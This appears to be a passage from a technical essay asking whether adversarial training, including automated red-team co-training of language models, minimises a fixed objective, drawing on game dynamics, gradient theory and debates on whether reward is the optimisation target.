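Paulus and colleagues make an observation that at first seems to remove the moving target altogether. Their defender maximises its reward R minus β times a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. If it could choose its answers to each prompt x separately, the best probability of an answer y would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

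This formula has no term for the attacker. Suppose a safe and an unsafe answer to a prompt are equally likely under the reference model, and the safe one earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy is about 22,000 times as likely to give the safe answer as the unsafe one, however often the attacker sends that prompt.

A defender that stored a separate answer policy for every prompt would therefore have a fixed objective even against a learned adversary. A small enough gradient step on one prompt would lower the loss on that prompt and leave the other losses unchanged, so any fixed weighted sum of the losses would never rise. The attacker would affect only the order in which prompts improve. In the toy payoff, by contrast, the defender has to use the same number θ against both ω = 1 and ω = −1, and any change to θ that helps against one hurts against the other.

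Two things can keep this result from holding in practice. First, in the paper's version of the formula, the reward also depends on the seed request, which the defender does not see. If a rewritten prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses each. Second, and more importantly, a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training it on new attacks changes its answers to earlier ones, so the attacker's choice of prompts determines which errors the model corrects and which it may reintroduce.

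### Forgetting and stored attacks

*DACE* (2026) describes this as a common way for co-training to go wrong: the attacker settles on a few rewarding kinds of attack, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. It defines a statistic for the second problem. Take the attacks that succeeded at step t₀, replay them against the defender at a later step t, and compute

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big].$$

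ASR_t(x) is the probability that attack x succeeds against the defender at step t. The defender counts as having forgotten if F exceeds a small positive tolerance.

F indicates forgetting only when the defender becomes weaker than it was at t₀, when the attacks first worked. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time at t₀, training reduces that to 10%, and the rate later climbs back to 50%. The defender has lost most of what it had learned, yet F is −0.1. Comparing the current success rate with the lowest rate since t₀ would detect this relapse.

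To counter both problems, *DACE* rewards the attacker for varying its strategies and replays a pool of stored attacks to the defender during training. Like the archive in fictitious play, the pool keeps old attacks in the defender's loss after the attacker stops using them, so part of the defender's objective changes only when the pool or its weighting changes.

*MAGIC* builds a pool of attacks and uses it to teach the attacker by imitation before the game begins, because an untrained attacker is too weak. This gives the defender a stronger opponent early on, but does not by itself stop the defender from forgetting those attacks later.

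## What can "fixed objective" mean, and which meanings depend on the adversary?

The working definition of a fixed objective combines two claims, and someone who uses the phrase may have a third in mind as well:

- Definition: one can write down a function of θ before training starts.
- Descent: the learner's updates lower that function.
- Explanation: the function explains which solutions training returns.

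The definition claim holds for φ under either adversary, because the formula for φ contains the loss, the data and the allowed set Δ, but not the adversary's search method. The claim is also weak, because ‖θ‖² can be written down in advance too, and nobody would call it the objective of adversarial training.

Descent depends on how the adversary computes its choice, because an adversary with old parameters can push the learner in either direction from the same θ.

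### What a falling loss leaves unexplained

Even when φ falls at every step, it may do little to determine where training ends. For example, if the learner has two parameters and the payoff is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)ω, with ω between −1 and 1, then φ = |θ₁ + θ₂ − 1|, which is zero everywhere on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Each update changes both parameters by the same amount, so θ₁ − θ₂ never changes. With a best-response adversary and steps of 0.1, a learner that starts at (0, 0) reaches (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (1, −1) reaches (1.5, −0.5). Reducing φ brings the learner to the line, and the starting point determines where on the line it ends.

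One can test whether φ explains the outcome of training by keeping φ the same and changing the algorithm. On Balcan and colleagues' synthetic data, minimising φ directly kept 70% accuracy under attack, while alternating refits ended at 0%. So φ predicted the outcome only when the algorithm minimised it. In deep networks, because of robust overfitting, the stopping time can affect robustness on new images as much as the training method does.

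### Does descent require a gradient?

An update can lower a fixed function without being the gradient of any function. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example from reinforcement learning without an adversary. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that should raise its return, but many implementations omit a discount factor that the theory applies to later decisions. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

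In their example, an agent makes two decisions and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. It gets them right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each controlled by its own parameter. With a discount factor γ, the common update is

$$(\gamma\,p_1'p_2,\;\; p_1p_2'),$$

where p′ is the slope of each probability in its parameter. If this were a gradient, differentiating the first entry by θ₂ and the second by θ₁ would give the same result. They give γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1. But if γ is above zero, both entries have the same signs as the gradient of p₁p₂, so every small enough update still raises the chance of a reward.

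Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that this is typical. If an update g makes an acute angle with the downhill direction of a loss 𝓛, there is a symmetric positive definite matrix M with

$$g=-M^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L.$$

This is natural gradient descent, which is steepest descent under a different measure of distance. In the two-decision example, M⁻¹ multiplies the first entry by γ. Requiring the update to equal a function's gradient would therefore be too strict, so the descent claim is only about whether the function decreases.

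Which function training decreases also matters. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, a single parameter sets the probability p of one action, the total return is 198p − 99, and γ is zero. The common update is −2p(1 − p), which drives p to zero and the return to −99, the worst possible value. Since the derivative of p with respect to the parameter is p(1 − p), this update is exact gradient descent on 2p. Training therefore decreases a fixed function at every small enough step, but decreasing that function also decreases the return.

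Other algorithms are designed to find a fixed point, where the update leaves the parameters unchanged, rather than a minimum. Temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), estimates the future reward from each state by moving its estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With one state, a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.5, the target for an estimate V is 1 + 0.5V. The target is 1 when V = 0 and 1.5 when V = 1, and it equals the estimate only at the fixed point, V = 2.

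Nota and Thomas note that the expected TD(0) update is not generally a gradient. With linear estimates, it still converges to a unique fixed point under standard conditions, but with nonlinear estimates it can diverge. An update that isn't a gradient may cycle without reaching a fixed point, and if it does reach one, that point need not be the best. Similarly, the stable models in performative prediction are fixed points but need not be optimal.

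### The training examples keep changing

With an exact best response, the loss calculated at each training step is a value of the same function φ, at the current θ, even though the adversary changes the training data at every step. The changing data might suggest that there is nothing fixed to minimise, partly because "loss" can mean either a mathematical function or the numbers that a computer calculates during training. *Four usages of loss in AI*, a forum essay, is about ambiguities of this kind.

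A useful test is whether we can compute the loss from θ without knowing the history of the run. Given enough computation, we can do this for φ, but not for the loss on the images that Hamm and Mehra froze in each round, because those images depend on earlier classifiers.

Data often change during ordinary minimisation. The k-means algorithm sorts points into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Each centre's points keep changing, but both steps lower the total squared distance from points to centres. An adversary's choices raise the payoff instead, so the learner can't safely refit in full as k-means does.

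### Someone chose the attack set

φ is fixed only once somebody has chosen Δ, and the choice can decide which model is best. Take two linear classifiers and an adversary that can move every feature by ε. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature with mean 1, so its worst-case margin at the class mean is 1 − ε. The other puts a weight of 1 on each of ten features with mean 0.3, and its worst-case margin is 3 − 10ε.

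| ε | One strong feature | Ten weaker features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The classifier with ten features has the larger margin, and so the lower loss, until ε passes about 0.22.

This objection is correct, but it applies to every loss function. Designers also choose the data, the labels and any penalty on the weights. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, compares two statistical notions of error and finds that they differ in their normative as well as their epistemological implications. Choosing Δ is likewise partly a judgement about which failures matter. Once designers have chosen Δ, the definition claim holds for the run.

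If Δ follows a schedule, such as a pixel limit that rises from 2/255 to 8/255 over ten epochs, the loss is settled before training but depends on the epoch as well as on θ. Revising Δ in response to results is a bigger change. Suppose developers attack each finished model, add the successful attacks to Δ and train again. Each run has its own fixed φ, but the next φ depends on the last model, so the developers act like a learned adversary that responds after a very long delay.

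Adding attacks is safer than replacing them. If the new set keeps all the old attacks, the new worst-case loss is at least as high as the old one at every θ, so training that brings the new loss below 0.5 also brings the old loss below 0.5. Replacing the old attacks gives no such guarantee.

### Counting the adversary as part of the state

With a learned adversary, the update to θ also depends on the adversary's parameters ω. We can instead treat the pair z = (θ, ω) as the thing being trained. With full-batch gradients and constant step sizes, z determines its own next value, and we can ask whether some function V(z) always falls. If such a function always existed, every training process would have a fixed objective in this extended sense.

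Such a V does not always exist. A path of z that returns to its starting point rules it out, just as a returning θ rules out a function of θ alone. A path that comes arbitrarily close to its starting point again rules out any continuous V, because V falls by a definite amount at the first step and can only decrease after that, so it can't get close to its initial value again.

In continuous time, the players in the toy game θω move around a circle, so no quantity that depends only on their positions can decrease all the way round. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove something similar for a large family of learning rules in zero-sum games. Under these rules, each player favours the actions that would have earned most so far, with a penalty that keeps the choice from becoming too concentrated. If the game has an equilibrium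 in which every action has a positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start, infinitely often. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant along each path, much as θ² + ω² does in the toy game. In games without such an equilibrium, that quantity falls until play concentrates on the actions used in equilibria.

Related results cover replicator dynamics, in which actions that do better than average become more common. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that almost every path in a zero-sum evolutionary game is recurrent if and only if the game has an equilibrium of this kind. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) converts a class of games that change over time into fixed games with more players, and proves that play in those fixed games is still recurrent. In its evolving rock-paper-scissors example, play never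 settles, but the average of play over time converges to an equilibrium.

The argument from returning paths does not cover every failure, because some paths that fail never return. For example, when the players take simultaneous steps on θω, they spiral outwards, so the function −(θ² + ω²) falls at every step. This function depends only on the extended state and can be written down before training, but it falls because the players are moving away from the solution.

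Shoji and colleagues extend their result to losses that change over time by treating time t as another coordinate of the state, which makes descent even easier to find. If the only requirement is that some quantity decreases, −t qualifies, and every process counts as descent on it. This trivial case goes against the spirit of their work, which starts from a loss that measures task performance, but their mathematics doesn't exclude it.

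A theorem by Charles Conley shows how much the objector can claim in general. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes it as showing that every dynamical system eventually cycles, under a loose enough definition of cycling. A point is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with arbitrarily small jumps along the way. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares these jumps to rounding errors that somebody manipulates. Conley proved that for any continuous rule on a closed and bounded set, some function falls everywhere except at chain recurrent points and stays constant on each connected group of them.

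A suitable function always exists, but it is flat exactly where cycling occurs. In the continuous-time toy game, small jumps can carry the players from any circle to any other, so Conley's function is constant everywhere. The theorem also does not cover randomness, such as the random choice of training batches. Including ω in the state accounts only for the adversary's history. A function that does fall may also be hard to find. Biggar and colleagues prove that no rule that always converges to equilibrium in this way can have both efficiently computable steps and an efficiently computable function that tracks its progress, unless two classes of computational problem, PPAD and CLS, are the same.

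Some joint functions still bound the worst-case loss φ. For the payoff θω − ω²/4 with a fast enough adversary, the sum of φ and the adversary's shortfall decreases until both players reach the solution. The shortfall is never negative, so this sum is an upper bound on φ, and minimizing it guarantees a low worst-case loss. Neither −t nor −(θ² + ω²) gives such a bound.

One can also ask how much of a game's motion is descent, since the players' combined gradients need not come from a single function, as *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) also points out. Letcher, Balduzzi and Racanière (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, separate the derivatives of those gradients into a symmetric part, which relates to descent on one function, and an antisymmetric part, which relates to motion that conserves a quantity. For θω − ω²/4, the derivatives split as

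$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric matrix comes entirely from the penalty on ω. Without the penalty, only the circulating part remains.

### Ordinary training does not descend perfectly either

Ordinary gradient descent also sometimes raises its loss. On the function λθ²/2, a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so θ overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step raises the loss. The loss rises when λ is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

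Neural networks can cross that line without training diverging. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the central flow, a proposed description of such runs that averages out the oscillations and follows the loss downhill within the region where the sharpest curvature stays below 2/η. The paper derives this flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in one regime. *Edge Flow* (2026) develops a related model and finds that a finer discretisation suppressed the spikes in the loss but kept the mechanism that stabilises training. In these models, the spikes are departures from an underlying downward trend.

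The descent claim therefore comes in degrees. Shoji and colleagues suggest a workable weaker version, which requires only that the loss be lower after some fixed window of time than it was at the beginning. Applied to φ in examples from earlier sections, it separates temporary setbacks from cycling:

| Training | What φ does from moment to moment | What φ does over a longer window |
|---|---|---|
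| Two tied attacks, answered one at a time | Rises at every other step | Falls by 0.2 every two steps |
| θω − ω²/4, both players equally fast | Oscillates | Falls to about a fifth every 3.2 units of time |
| θω in continuous time | Oscillates | Returns to the same value each turn |
| θω with simultaneous steps of 0.1 | Oscillates | Its peaks are about 1.37 times as high after each full turn |

In the second row, a learned adversary that is no faster than the learner passes the weaker test, because the curvature in ω damps the oscillation. In the third and fourth rows, no window works. Learned adversaries therefore fail the descent claim to different degrees, and some best-response adversaries do not fully satisfy it.

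Shoji and colleagues show that the average of φ over a window falls steadily for any loss that passes their test. The drawback of this weaker version is that the average depends on the path θ has taken as well as on its current value.

Random batches can cause a deeper departure. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) analyses the noise they add to the updates and finds that the parameters spend most of their time near the low points of a potential Φ, which may differ from the training loss. In a two-dimensional example with a strong circulating force, the parameters circle a saddle point of the loss instead of settling at a minimum. This weakens the explanation claim for ordinary training too, because knowing the loss may not be enough to predict what training returns, even without an adversary.

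### From a fixed objective to a goal

A marble in a bowl loses height as it rolls to the bottom, but few people would say it is pursuing low height. Saying that a training process pursues low φ requires at least two further premises. Low φ must explain the results, not merely accompany them. The process must also compensate for disturbances, for example by finding another route to a low loss when something blocks the usual one. Plain gradient descent may not compensate for an adversary that misleads the learner indefinitely.

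Whether the trained model has a goal is a separate question. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning with model-free policy gradients need not produce an agent that seeks reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for earning reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it, and thinks that, similarly, a model trained to minimize loss need not aim to minimize it.

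*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer gwern disagrees with the general conclusion and considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two sides may partly mean different things by "target", since an algorithm can search for policies with high reward without producing a policy that selects actions to obtain reward. An agent that plans by calculating the reward of each possible action is a clearer case of a policy that does.

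*Two notions of a goal*, another forum essay, distinguishes between the success metric by which an agent learns and the target states it learns to pursue. On this view, reward is a success metric and usually not a target state. The essay also argues that an agent that keeps learning must weigh acting on its current targets against exploring for better ones, and that it must optimise reward to settle that conflict.

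For an adversarially trained image classifier, φ could serve as a success metric during training. But descent on φ gives no evidence that the finished classifier chooses its outputs because of their effect on φ, or that it would keep doing so on inputs unlike those in training. We would need evidence of both to say that the classifier pursues low φ.
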